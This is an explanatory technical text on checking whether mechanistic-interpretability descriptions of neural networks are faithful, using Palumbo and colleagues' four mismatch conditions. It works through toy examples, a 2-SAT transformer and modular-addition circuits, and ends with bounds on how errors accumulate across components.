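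Earlier work usually covered only some of the four conditions. Palumbo and colleagues compare their conditions with the evidence that Neel Nanda and colleagues gave in 2023 for a description of a network that adds modulo 113. That evidence resembles component equivalence and component replaceability, but none of it corresponds to the prefix conditions.

### An example with ten inputs

Suppose a network receives a whole number x from 0 to 9, with each number equally likely, and labels it "high" or "low". Its first component computes a hidden value v = x − 4.5, except when x is 7, where v is −0.2 instead of 2.5. Its second component returns "high" if v is greater than −0.5, and "low" otherwise.

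The description also has two steps. The first checks whether x is at least 5, and the second outputs "high" if it is and "low" if it is not. The map α sends v to true if v is above 0 and to false otherwise, while γ sends true to +1 and false to −1. The input and the final output need no translation.

| x | v | α(v) | Description's first step | Network's output | Description's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
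| 4 | −0.5 | false | false | low | low |
| 5 | 0.5 | true | true | high | high |
| 7 | −0.2 | false | true | high | high |
| 8 | 3.5 | true | true | high | high |

The description gives the right output for all ten inputs, but it makes two errors on input 7. Its first step gives true, but α maps the network's activation, −0.2, to false. Its second step turns false into "low", but the network turns −0.2 into "high". The errors cancel when the whole description runs, because the second step receives true instead of false.

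The four conditions give these mismatch rates, which are exact because there are only ten inputs:

| Condition | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.1 | 0 |
| Component equivalence | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0 | 0 |
| Component replaceability | 0 | 0.1 |

All the mismatches come from the input 7. Prefix equivalence detects the error in the middle of the computation, but its second rate is zero because the final outputs agree. An analyst who checked only this condition would conclude that just the first step was wrong.

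Component equivalence finds both errors by giving the second step the false value that α reads from −0.2, but it doesn't show that they cancel. A description with two error rates of 0.1 could still give the wrong output for two inputs in ten.

Prefix replaceability holds here. When the description replaces the first component, it outputs true for 7, which γ maps to +1. The second component therefore receives +1 instead of −0.2 and correctly returns "high".

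Component replaceability gives the opposite diagnosis from prefix equivalence. Replacing the first component does not change the output, for the reason just given, but replacing the second changes the output for 7 to "low". An analyst using this condition would therefore attribute the error only to the second step.

In a network this short, some entries duplicate the same test. For instance, the two prefix conditions are identical at the last component because both compare the description's final output with the network's. Only components in the middle of a longer chain have four different conditions.

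The cancelled errors would matter to someone who wanted to modify the network. Raising the second component's threshold from −0.5 to 0 would change the output for 7 from "high" to "low", even though the description and α imply that only the sign of v counts and so the output should stay the same.

The mismatches come from the translation map α, not from the description's two steps. If α instead maps v to true whenever v is above −0.5, all eight mismatch rates fall to zero. The conditions therefore test a description together with its translation maps, and here the false claim is that the network represents "at least 5" by a positive v.

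A bad γ can raise the replaceability rates but not the equivalence rates, because the equivalence conditions don't use γ. If γ sends false to −0.3 instead of −1, the second component returns "high" for every number from 0 to 4 when the description replaces the first component. Both replaceability rates for that component then rise to 0.5.

### Branches and redundant copies

The formulas above are for a chain, but real networks branch. An attention layer, for example, contains several attention heads, which are separate units that work in parallel. Palumbo and colleagues give a method for converting a branching network into a chain, and they also restate the four conditions for arbitrary graphs. The description must then be a graph of the same shape, with an α and a γ for every node. A node's prefix is everything upstream of it. For component equivalence, the description's version of a node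 receives the translated values of all the network nodes that feed into that node. For replaceability, a value from the description overwrites one node's value, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

Palumbo and colleagues sketch how to apply the conditions to Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small. The analyst lays out the circuit head by head and adds dummy nodes, which might output a constant, for the heads that supposedly play no part in the task. Palumbo and colleagues don't run the test because the published description doesn't specify how the network combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job. It also doesn't specify whether the signal that suppresses the repeated name encodes the name itself or its position in the sentence. The analyst would have to choose an answer to each question before using the conditions to test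 it.

Heads that do the same job also create a problem for the conditions themselves. Suppose two components, A and B, each output 10 if x is at least 5 and −10 otherwise, and a final component returns "high" if the larger value is above 2. The description correctly treats A and B as two copies of "is x at least 5?". But the analyst wrongly assumes that only the sign of their values matters, so γ again sends true to +1 and false to −1.

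If the description replaces only A, the +1 is too small to produce "high" by itself, but B still supplies a 10 and the output is right. The output is also right if the description replaces only B, because A is intact. The mismatch rates for all four conditions are zero at every node. But if the description replaces A and B together, the larger value is never above 1, and the network returns "low" for every number from 5 to 9. The description is right about what each copy computes, but γ translates true into a value too small for the final component, and this error doesn't affect the output when one copy is intact.

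Palumbo and colleagues consider two remedies. Merging the two copies into one node would expose the error, but the analyst could no longer check the copies separately. The more general remedy is parallel replacement, in which the description replaces any set of nodes at once. For every such set, the values at every node should match those of the original network with probability at least 1 − ε, after translation where necessary.

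They call this condition preliminary and acknowledge that nobody can check it efficiently. The number of sets doubles with each additional node, so the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form more than 10⁴³ sets. The problem is less severe in a chain because every value passes through the next component. Even in a chain, though, replacing several separate components at once would make the component conditions stricter.

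The Mary-and-John circuit shows how strong the masking can be. Ablating a head in effect tests the description "this head contributes nothing to the task". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating the three main heads that copy the right name to the output changes the logit difference between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual ablations.

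Gong and colleagues find such backup heads without testing every set. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This takes 284 evaluations for 141 candidates. If one of the eight known backup heads and one other head are picked at random, the method ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that measured heads only in the intact network. But the analyst has to know which heads to remove first. With other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

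The compensating heads may not be spare copies. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are counterweights, which constantly oppose the main components. Removing a main component also removes the signal the counterweight responds to, so the counterweight's opposition weakens and part of the original behaviour survives. To test this, they gradually changed a main component's signal from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer. A spare copy should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change.

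In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 units had a nearly linear response. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the Mary-and-John task also had a nearly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. They caution that their test shows the response is smooth but doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a line. If they are right, "backup" is a misleading description of these heads in the intact network. The backup and counterweight accounts both explain why ablating the main heads alone has so little effect, so that result doesn't distinguish between them.

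### Compiling the description back into a network

Palumbo and colleagues believe their four conditions are necessary, but concede that they may not always be sufficient. One reason is redundant copies. Another is that the conditions put no limit on α and γ, so a false description can still pass if one of these maps does part of the computation, as α did when it performed the squaring for the absolute-value network.

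They also informally propose two stricter conditions. Both involve a compiler, a program that translates the description into a neural network while preserving its semantics. The strong condition requires the compiled network to be identical to the original, including every parameter. The weak condition requires only that the two networks have the same architecture and number of parameters. They use neither condition in their tests and leave both as goals for future work because the conditions are hard to establish in practice.

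Meeting the weak condition shows only that some network with this architecture could carry out the description, not that this one does. For example, "always zero" passes for the absolute-value network because the same architecture computes it when all the weights are zero. The strong condition rules out approximate descriptions. If the compiler preserves semantics and the description gives even one wrong output, the compiled network can't be the original.

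*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that Palumbo and colleagues regard as a step in this direction. It starts from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the layers of a transformer. It first computes which values each variable can take. It then translates the operations one at a time, turning those that work on each position separately into MLPs and those that move information between positions into attention. Finally, it assigns these parts to layers and fills in the weights.

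One program compiled with Tracr computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The compiled transformer has four layers, two of which do nothing, and uses 14 numbers at each position. Each variable has its own directions in the activations. Trained networks often pack many features into fewer dimensions, so a network that had learned the same program would probably have different weights. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales the activations.

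The strong condition also depends on how much the compiler can rearrange the description. A compiler that preserved only the input-output function could translate "square the number, then take the root" into ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and this false description would satisfy the condition. Tracr merges consecutive operations that work on each position separately, so it would combine the squaring and the root into a single step. The condition tests procedure only if the compiler keeps the description's steps separate.

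In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) go in the opposite direction, from network to program. They prove that a transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact equivalent in a version of RASP, provided that a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. But the program grows exponentially with the size of the network. Like the composite function that Millière and Buckner considered, it is exact at every step but does not help a reader understand the network.

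The errors arise when Huang and colleagues simplify the program by removing parts that have little effect on the output and replacing others with simple standard operations. They accept the result if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs, counting an input as a match only if the predictions agree at every position the network was trained to predict. This limits the output mismatch rate to 0.1 but does not limit mismatches in the intermediate values.

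The method often recovered short, readable programs from small transformers that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. One such program closes brackets by counting them. The method did not recover such programs from transformers that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that those networks rely on more tangled mechanisms, though the search could also have missed a short program.

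## The four conditions tested on two small transformers

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a logic problem and checked a description of it one component at a time. They reported this in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, the first version of the paper that sets out the four conditions. They also applied the conditions to Neel Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113. Both networks are tiny compared with language models and each does a single task, so an analyst can try to describe everything they compute.

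### The logic problem and the network

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining two literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example, (x₀ ∨ x₁)(¬x₀ ∨ x₁) is satisfiable, because both clauses are true whenever x₁ is. Adding (x₀ ∨ ¬x₁)(¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) makes it unsatisfiable, because each of the four clauses rules out a different one of the four ways to set x₀ and x₁.

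Palumbo and colleagues generated two million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable, and trained the network on 60 per cent of them. The network processes a formula symbol by symbol and outputs its answer at a final colon. It has two blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP with 512 hidden neurons, and it classifies 99.76 per cent of test formulas correctly. For the analysis, they generated another 200,000 formulas and kept 80,000 of them to test the description.

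### Parsing, evaluating and taking an OR

The first of the description's three components parses the formula into a list of ten clauses. Attention in the first block suggested this, because the position of each clause's second literal takes information mainly from that clause's two literals. In the second block, the colon token attends mostly to those ten positions.

The second component covers the rest of the network up to the hidden neurons of the second MLP. Only 34 of these neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". How strongly a neuron responds to a formula depends on which assignments satisfy the formula. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and Palumbo and colleagues write φ[TFFFF] for the statement that formula φ is true when x₀ is true and the other four variables are false. In the description, each neuron evaluates the formula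 on one or more assignments and returns true or false. The third component takes an OR of the 34 values, so the answer is "satisfiable" if any of them is true.

This is a brute-force search. The number of assignments doubles with each added variable, and much faster methods exist for formulas with many variables, but 32 assignments fit easily into 512 neurons.

A single neuron can evaluate an assignment because an assignment satisfies a formula exactly when the formula contains no clause that the assignment makes false. For instance, TFFFF makes (¬x₀ ∨ x₁) false. A neuron can start from a positive value and subtract a large amount for every such clause, so that ReLU returns zero if the formula contains even one. Palumbo and colleagues show that the second block's attention can supply the information about which clauses occur, but this proves only that the architecture can work this way. The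 trained neurons don't follow this scheme exactly. For every assignment that raises a neuron's average activation, some formula it satisfies does not activate the neuron enough.

They therefore wrote two versions of the second component. The simpler one describes each neuron as a disjunction of assignments, including an assignment if the neuron's average activation on formulas it satisfies is above 0.5. The other uses decision trees with at most four leaves, trained to predict from all 32 truth values whether the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. The trees can include negations, which seem necessary for some neurons because certain assignments lower their activation.

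| Neuron | Disjunction version: true if | Decision-tree version: true if |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | φ[TFFFF] or φ[TFTFF] or φ[TTFFF] | φ[TFFFF] |
| 29 | φ[FTTFF] | φ[FTTFF], but neither φ[FFFFT] nor φ[TTTTT] |
| 36 | φ[TTFFF] | φ[TTFFF], but not φ[FTFTF] |

### Building α and γ

Palumbo and colleagues first made a standard vector for every possible clause, to translate the first block's activations into clauses. They gave the network ten copies of the clause, restricted attention so that each copy's activations depended only on that copy, and averaged the activations over the ten positions. The map α₁ compares the activations at each second literal with all the standard vectors and returns the clause whose vector points in the most similar direction. The map γ₁ writes the standard vectors for the description's ten clauses into those positions and fills every other position, including the colon's,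 with the average activations from the training formulas.

For the hidden layer, α₂ returns true for each of the 34 neurons whose activation is above 0.5. In the other direction, γ₂ sets a neuron to 2 if the description's value for it is true, and every other hidden neuron to 0. It also replaces the signal that bypasses the MLP with its average. The final answers need no translation.

### Results for each component

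The table gives each mismatch rate as an upper confidence bound from the test formulas. Where there are two figures, the first is for the decision trees and the second is for the disjunctions.

| Condition | First block | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 / 0.309 | 0.0128 / 0.00290 |
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 / 0.309 | 0.00433 |
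| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 / 0.00290 | 0.0128 / 0.00290 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 / 0.00290 | 0.00433 |

In the first block, α₁ recovered all ten clauses of every test formula, as long as (x₀ ∨ x₁) and (x₁ ∨ x₀) count as the same clause. If the order of the literals must also match, ε rises to 0.849. Guessing the order would still do far worse, getting all ten clauses right in only about one formula in a thousand. Ignoring the order is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference and the second block treats both orders almost identically.

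Replacing the first block with the description changes the network's answer on up to 4.2 per cent of formulas, about 17 times the network's own error rate. The parsing was perfect, so these changes must come from the activations that γ₁ supplies. The real activations at a clause's position also contain some information from earlier clauses, and those at the colon vary between formulas. The standard vectors and averages omit this information and variation, which the second block evidently uses to some extent. Being able to read the clauses perfectly from the activations therefore doesn't show that the activations contain nothing else that matters.

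In the hidden layer, the decision trees fail the equivalence conditions on about 18 per cent of formulas, and the disjunctions fail them on about 31 per cent. These rates are higher than the error rates for individual neurons because a formula counts as a match only if all 34 values are right. If errors were independent and equally common in every neuron, error rates of about 0.6 and 1.1 per cent per neuron would produce these failure rates.

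The prefix and component figures agree in this layer because the parser made no errors to carry into the later steps. Palumbo and colleagues had to insert parsing errors on purpose to see how the two kinds of condition can give different results.

In the test of component equivalence for the output layer, α₂ turns the network's own hidden activations into true and false, and the description takes the OR of these values. The result disagrees with the network's answer on about 0.4 per cent of formulas, slightly more than for the whole disjunction description, which does not use the network's activations. This is probably because α₂ discards how strongly each neuron is active, which the output layer uses.

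### Worse inside, better at the output

The disjunctions predict the hidden neurons much less accurately than the trees do, but their final answers differ from the network's less than a quarter as often as the trees' answers do. This is because an OR tolerates many errors in its inputs. If five neurons are active and the description finds only three of them, the answer is the same. Wrongly predicting that a neuron is active is also harmless on a satisfiable formula, since the answer should be "satisfiable" anyway.

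The published lists of assignments show that the 34 neurons in the disjunction version together cover all 32 assignments, so the OR is true exactly when the formula has a solution. The description is therefore a perfect 2-SAT solver, and the mismatches behind its ε of 0.0029 are exactly the network's mistakes, none of which it predicts. Any other correct solver, including the fast textbook methods, would have had the same mismatch rate at the output, so only the checks on intermediate values give a reason to prefer brute-force search as the description.

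The decision trees don't solve the problem perfectly. No tree covers the assignments TFTFF or TTTFT, so if one of these is a formula's only solution, the description returns "unsatisfiable". The description can also fail when trees do cover a formula's solutions. Neuron 36 requires φ[TTFFF] without φ[FTFTF], neuron 150 requires φ[FTFTF] without φ[TTFFF], and no other tree covers either assignment. The description therefore also returns "unsatisfiable" for a formula with exactly these two solutions.

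In the disjunction version, three neurons respond to TFTFF. Each may respond too weakly or irregularly for a small tree to capture that response, even though their combined effect is enough for the network to answer correctly. Each tree is trained only for accuracy on its own neuron, regardless of whether the 34 trees together cover every case.

At the output, the trees' ε of 0.0128 is about five times the network's error rate, so at least roughly four-fifths of their mismatches must be formulas that the network classifies correctly and the trees get wrong. This much disagreement leaves no basis for using the trees to explain the network's mistakes. Every tree also requires at least one assignment that satisfies the formula, so the trees never call an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable and cannot reproduce that mistake if the network makes it.

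### Amplification

The low replaceability figures for the hidden layer depend on γ₂ setting "true" neurons to 2, although α₂ counts any activation above 0.5 as true. When Palumbo and colleagues used 0.5 in both directions, ε rose from 0.0128 to 0.249 for the trees and from 0.0029 to 0.135 for the disjunctions.

The arithmetic of the output layer explains why. The signal that bypasses the MLP lowers the score for "satisfiable" by up to nearly 6, and each of the 34 neurons raises it by at least 2.9 times its activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 adds at least 5.8, which is usually enough to offset the bypass signal by itself. With an activation of 0.5, it may add only 1.45, so several neurons have to be active together. The disjunctions are probably less affected because they mark more neurons as true.

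The output layer is therefore a weighted sum with a threshold, and it behaves like an OR only if a single active neuron is strong enough to decide the answer. Many neurons in the network are not that strong. Neuron 10, for example, has an average activation of about 1.5 on formulas that TFFFF satisfies. The amplified γ₂ tests the description with cleaner and often stronger signals than the network produces. But a value of 0.5 is also unfair, because it is the weakest activation that α₂ would count as true. Setting each neuron to its typical activation when true would be a more realistic test than either.

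### The overall verdict on the logic network

The decision-tree description is a 0.182-accurate interpretation of the network and the disjunction description is a 0.309-accurate one, because the definition uses each description's largest mismatch rate. Lower is better, so the trees rank higher, even though the disjunctions predict the answer better.

These overall figures also depend on how the analysts divided the network into components. If they had treated the whole second block as one component, both descriptions would have an overall ε of 0.0418, the replaceability figure for the first block. The descriptions would be no more accurate, but none of the conditions would cover the hidden neurons.

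There is good evidence that the network as a whole parses the clauses and tries all the assignments. However, predictions of which neurons will be active on a given formula get at least one neuron wrong about one time in five.

### Addition on a circle

The second network's intermediate values are continuous rather than true or false, which raises a new problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-block transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and learned to add the others only much later, a delay known as grokking.

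Their description of the trained network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w_k = 2πk/113, it has three steps:

1. *Encode*: turn a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for each frequency, and do the same for b.
2. *Add the angles*: combine these values into the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b). The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
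3. *Choose*: give every possible answer c the score Σ_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), and return the c with the highest score.

When c is the right answer, all five cosines are 1 and the score is 5. One frequency alone would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and a full turn is 113. At frequency 35, the same answer has a cosine of −0.99, and its score over all five frequencies is only 1.4.

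Nanda and colleagues found that the step-2 formulas accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the matching directions of the MLP's activations. The step-3 formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Substituting it for the logits lowered the network's loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They took such improvements as confirmation that the network's answers come from these formulas. The low loss does show that the formulas are sufficient for the task, but the improvement also shows that the description leaves out something in the network that makes its predictions slightly worse.

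Palumbo and colleagues tested the same three steps on the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training data. Both α and γ were linear maps fitted to the training pairs. With the definition of equality they settled on, they found no mismatch under any of the four conditions, which gives the ε of 0.000335.

### When two values count as equal

The values in the first two steps are real numbers, so without rounding the equivalence conditions give an ε of 1 for both steps. The analyst has to discretise the values by deciding which to treat as the same. The table shows how much this decision affected the equivalence results in both networks.

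| Component | Values count as equal if | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Logic network, first block | they list the same clauses with the literals in the same order | 0.849 |
| Logic network, first block | they list the same clauses | 0.0000374 |
| Addition network, step 1 | they are identical | 1 |
| Addition network, step 1 | they agree after rounding to three decimal places | 0.000335 |
| Addition network, step 2 | they are identical | 1 |
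| Addition network, step 2 | they agree after rounding to one decimal place | 1 |
| Addition network, step 2 | they lead to the same answers in the rest of the description and the rest of the network | 0.000335 |

Step 1 passes at three decimal places while step 2 fails at one because step 1 is an easier test. The network stores each of the 113 input numbers as a vector of 128 numbers, and a linear map on vectors of that size can send 113 independent vectors to almost any values the analyst chooses. In step 2, a single linear map must give the right values for thousands of pairs.

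Small errors can produce an ε of 1 at one decimal place. The step-2 value consists of ten numbers, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and all ten must round to the same digits. Suppose the description accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in each number, as in Nanda and colleagues' measurements. The typical error is then about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. A single number would match after rounding about a quarter of the time, and if the errors are independent, all ten would match for only about two pairs in a million. The fitted α may be more accurate than that, but an all-or-nothing match is a poor way to measure continuous values, because a description that is slightly off everywhere gets the same ε as one that is completely wrong. The share of variance explained would distinguish the two.

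The discretisation Palumbo and colleagues chose has the opposite weakness. It treats two step-2 values as equal when they lead to the same final answers, so the equivalence conditions at step 2 mostly repeat the test of the output. Passing them shows that a linear map can extract values from the activations that are good enough for step 3 to find the right sum, but does not show whether those values are the cosines and sines in the description. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such a discretisation removes variation with no later effect but also limits how far the equivalence conditions can validate the network's internal behaviour.

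If equality depends only on the final answer, the clock description can also pass when the values come from the "pizza" circuit for modular addition. After step 2, the clock circuit has the pair (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))). The pizza circuit has the same pair multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the difference between the inputs. If the factor is 0.5, then (−1, 0) becomes (−0.5, 0). Comparing the pairs rounded to one decimal place reveals this difference, but comparing final answers can miss it, because shrinking some of the cosines in step 3 leaves the right answer with the highest score unless nearly all of them vanish.

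The replaceability conditions compare final answers, so they don't involve this choice, and their result is more informative here. When Palumbo and colleagues converted the description's exact cosines and sines into activations, the remaining layers returned the original answer for every test pair. Those layers can therefore work with the values in the description, whether or not the earlier layers supply them exactly.

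The coarser notion of equality is better justified in the logic network, because an analyst can know before seeing any results that the order of two literals does not affect a clause's meaning. The test also remains demanding, since α₁ still has to find the right ten clauses among dozens of possible ones.

### Later accounts of modular addition

Researchers have since revised the description of how these networks add. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the earlier work described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. They studied a pizza network that adds modulo 59. Each neuron i in it has its own phase φ_i. It receives approximately cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ_i), up to a scaling factor, applies ReLU, and adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ_i). Summing over many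 neurons with evenly spread phases approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in a textbook approximation of an area. In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They trained 150 more networks and found the pattern in most of them, and they used it to prove bounds on the MLP's error.

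Yip and colleagues also found that an analyst who compared only the final scores would have picked the wrong procedure. The clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in the network's scores and the pizza formula for 86 per cent, although the network had the pizza architecture. They then split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and examined the contribution of the second part, which contributes most to the scores. For that part, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula for 85 per cent. The total looks like the output of a clock because a weaker signal at twice each main frequency strengthens the right answer where the pizza factor is close to zero.

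*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* gives a more general description, not a more detailed one. It is modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Since 113 is prime, exact remainders don't help in Nanda and colleagues' network, but its frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar way. Frequency 14 gives nearly equal scores to answers that are 8 apart, frequency 35 does the same for answers that are 42 apart, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency. The study found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies they learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The account fits so many networks partly because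 it doesn't specify how step 2 combines the two inputs.

The periodic features appear in quite different architectures too. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in a network that processes its inputs one after another, and finds that intervening on those frequencies in the weights affects the network's accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds them in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. These results support the encoding in step 1 and the use of trigonometric identities more than they support any one account of the neurons in between.

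Networks that multiply modulo a prime also show this regularity once their inputs are reordered. It was missed at first because, with the inputs ordered by size, the activations contain a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) orders the inputs by exponent instead. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, multiplying 2 by 4 amounts to adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. With the inputs in this order, a few frequencies stand out, and the analysis shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. An α based on ordering by size would have led researchers to reject this description, even though it is correct.

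## How errors accumulate

The substitution principle allows any number of exact replacements because exact equality is transitive: if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Approximate equality isn't transitive. Each of the two faulty ReLUs in the absolute-value network changes the output on 11 per cent of inputs, and because the two sets of inputs don't overlap, both together change it on 22 per cent. An analyst who accepts mismatch rates of up to 15 per cent would accept each replacement but not the result of both.

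The principle therefore fails once errors are allowed, and an analyst who checks a description piece by piece also has to work out how the errors combine. The mismatch rate at least gives a bound on the total. If a and c differ on some input, then a differs from b or b differs from c on that input, so the rate between a and c is at most the rate between a and b plus the rate between b and c. KL divergence lacks this property, which is called the triangle inequality.

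### Adding up component errors

Component equivalence starts each step of the description from the network's own activations, while prefix equivalence runs the description from the input, so that its mistakes carry forward. Palumbo and colleagues derive a limit on the prefix rate from the component rates. Take an input on which each of the description's first i components passes its component test. The first component gives the right symbol. The second then starts from the right symbol, and because it passes its own test, it gives the right symbol too. The same reasoning continues up to component i. A wrong value at that point therefore requires a failure in at least one of the i components. If each of them fails on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs,

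Pr[wrong value after i components] ≤ iε₀.

When the components have different rates, the limit is the sum of those rates.

If each component's failures are also independent of whether the description was right up to that point, the chance that the value is right after i components is at least (1 − ε₀)^i. The table compares the two bounds for ε₀ = 0.01.

| Components | Limit without assumptions, iε₀ | Limit under independence, 1 − (1 − ε₀)^i |
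|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.395 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.634 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.866 |

Assuming that components fail independently hardly lowers the limit for ten components. For a hundred, it gives a limit where the sum gives none, but that limit is too weak to be much use. The assumption is also hard to defend, because an unusual input may well cause several components to fail at once. Such overlap reduces the number of inputs on which the description goes wrong. If every component fails on the same 1 per cent of inputs, the description goes wrong on at most 1 per cent, no matter how many components it has. The error rate reaches iε₀ only if the components fail on different inputs and no later step corrects an error. Both conditions hold for the two faulty ReLUs.

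Guaranteeing a deep description by testing its components separately also takes many test inputs. Limiting the final mismatch rate to 1 per cent over 100 components requires a rate of at most 0.0001 for each component, and establishing that takes about 30,000 test inputs without a mismatch. If only the total mismatch rate matters, the prefix test can run the whole description and compare its final value with the network's, which takes about 300 inputs.

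### No such limit for replaceability

The argument fails for the conditions that compare final outputs. Component replaceability requires only that the network's answer stay the same when one component is replaced by the description's version. Different intermediate values can lead to the same answer, so the description can meet this condition even if its value after step i is wrong. When the whole description runs, its next component starts from that wrong value, which it hasn't been tested on.

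For example, a network might take a whole number from 0 to 9 and return "even" or "odd". Its first component copies the number, and its second checks whether the number is even. The description's first step adds 10 to the number. Its second step is a lookup table that has the right answers for 0 to 9 and returns "odd" for anything else. The maps α and γ leave numbers unchanged.

If the description replaces only the first component, the network's second component receives x + 10. The answer is still right, because x + 10 is even exactly when x is. Replacing only the second component also gives the right answer, because the table receives x. Both component replaceability rates are zero. But when the two steps of the description run together, the table receives numbers from 10 to 19 and always returns "odd", which is wrong for half the inputs. Checking component equivalence would have revealed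 the faulty first step, since x + 10 never equals x.

Palumbo and colleagues obtain the limit iε₀ for prefix replaceability only by further assuming that every component of the network is invertible, so that different intermediate values always lead to different outputs, and that γ exactly reverses α. Under these assumptions, a description with the right output also has the right intermediate value, so the earlier argument applies. Real networks rarely satisfy either assumption. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, picking the top answer discards the other logits, and an α that translates a long vector into a single symbol discards most of what the vector contains. Analysts therefore have to measure the prefix replaceability rate directly.

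### When later steps enlarge or shrink an error

A mismatch rate counts errors regardless of size. If the description's values are vectors, size matters because each later step can enlarge or shrink an error.

Let s_i be the network's activations after component i and u_i the description's values after the same number of steps. Both start from the same input, and for simplicity they use the same coordinates, so that no translation is necessary. Let δ_i be the largest error that the description's step i makes when it starts from the network's own activations, that is, the largest distance between h[i](s_{i−1}) and s_i. Let L_i be the sensitivity of h[i], the largest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two inputs. The triangle inequality, applied by way of the value h[i](s_{i−1}), gives

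|u_i − s_i| ≤ |h[i](u_{i−1}) − h[i](s_{i−1})| + |h[i](s_{i−1}) − s_i| ≤ L_i |u_{i−1} − s_{i−1}| + δ_i.

Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L_i and adds at most δ_i of its own. After n steps,

|u_n − s_n| ≤ Σ_i δ_i Π_{j>i} L_j.

The product is there because the error from step i passes through every later step. The table gives the limit for ten components with δ = 0.01 each.

| Sensitivity of each step | Limit on the final error | Part due to the first step | Part due to the last step |
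|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10.23 | 5.12 | 0.01 |

Depending on L, the same ten small errors can add up to a negligible or a very large total. If each step doubles distances, half of the limit on the total error comes from the first component, so an analyst gains the most from describing the early layers accurately. If each step halves distances, half comes from the last component, and inaccuracies in the early layers hardly matter.

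In a transformer, each attention or MLP step adds its result to its input, so the step can have a sensitivity of 1.1 even if the part it adds has a sensitivity of only 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.16 after ten steps but about 940 after 96, the number of steps in a 48-layer transformer with attention and an MLP in each layer.

These are worst cases, and typical errors can be far smaller. If L is 1 and ten errors of size 0.01 point in unrelated directions, their sum typically has size about 0.03 rather than 0.10, because they partly cancel. Errors that share a direction, such as those from a component whose output is always slightly too low, don't cancel.

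The formula is useless for a description with a sharp threshold. The question "is x at least 5?" has different answers for 5 and for any number below it, however close, so its sensitivity is infinite. For such steps an analyst has to go back to mismatch rates.

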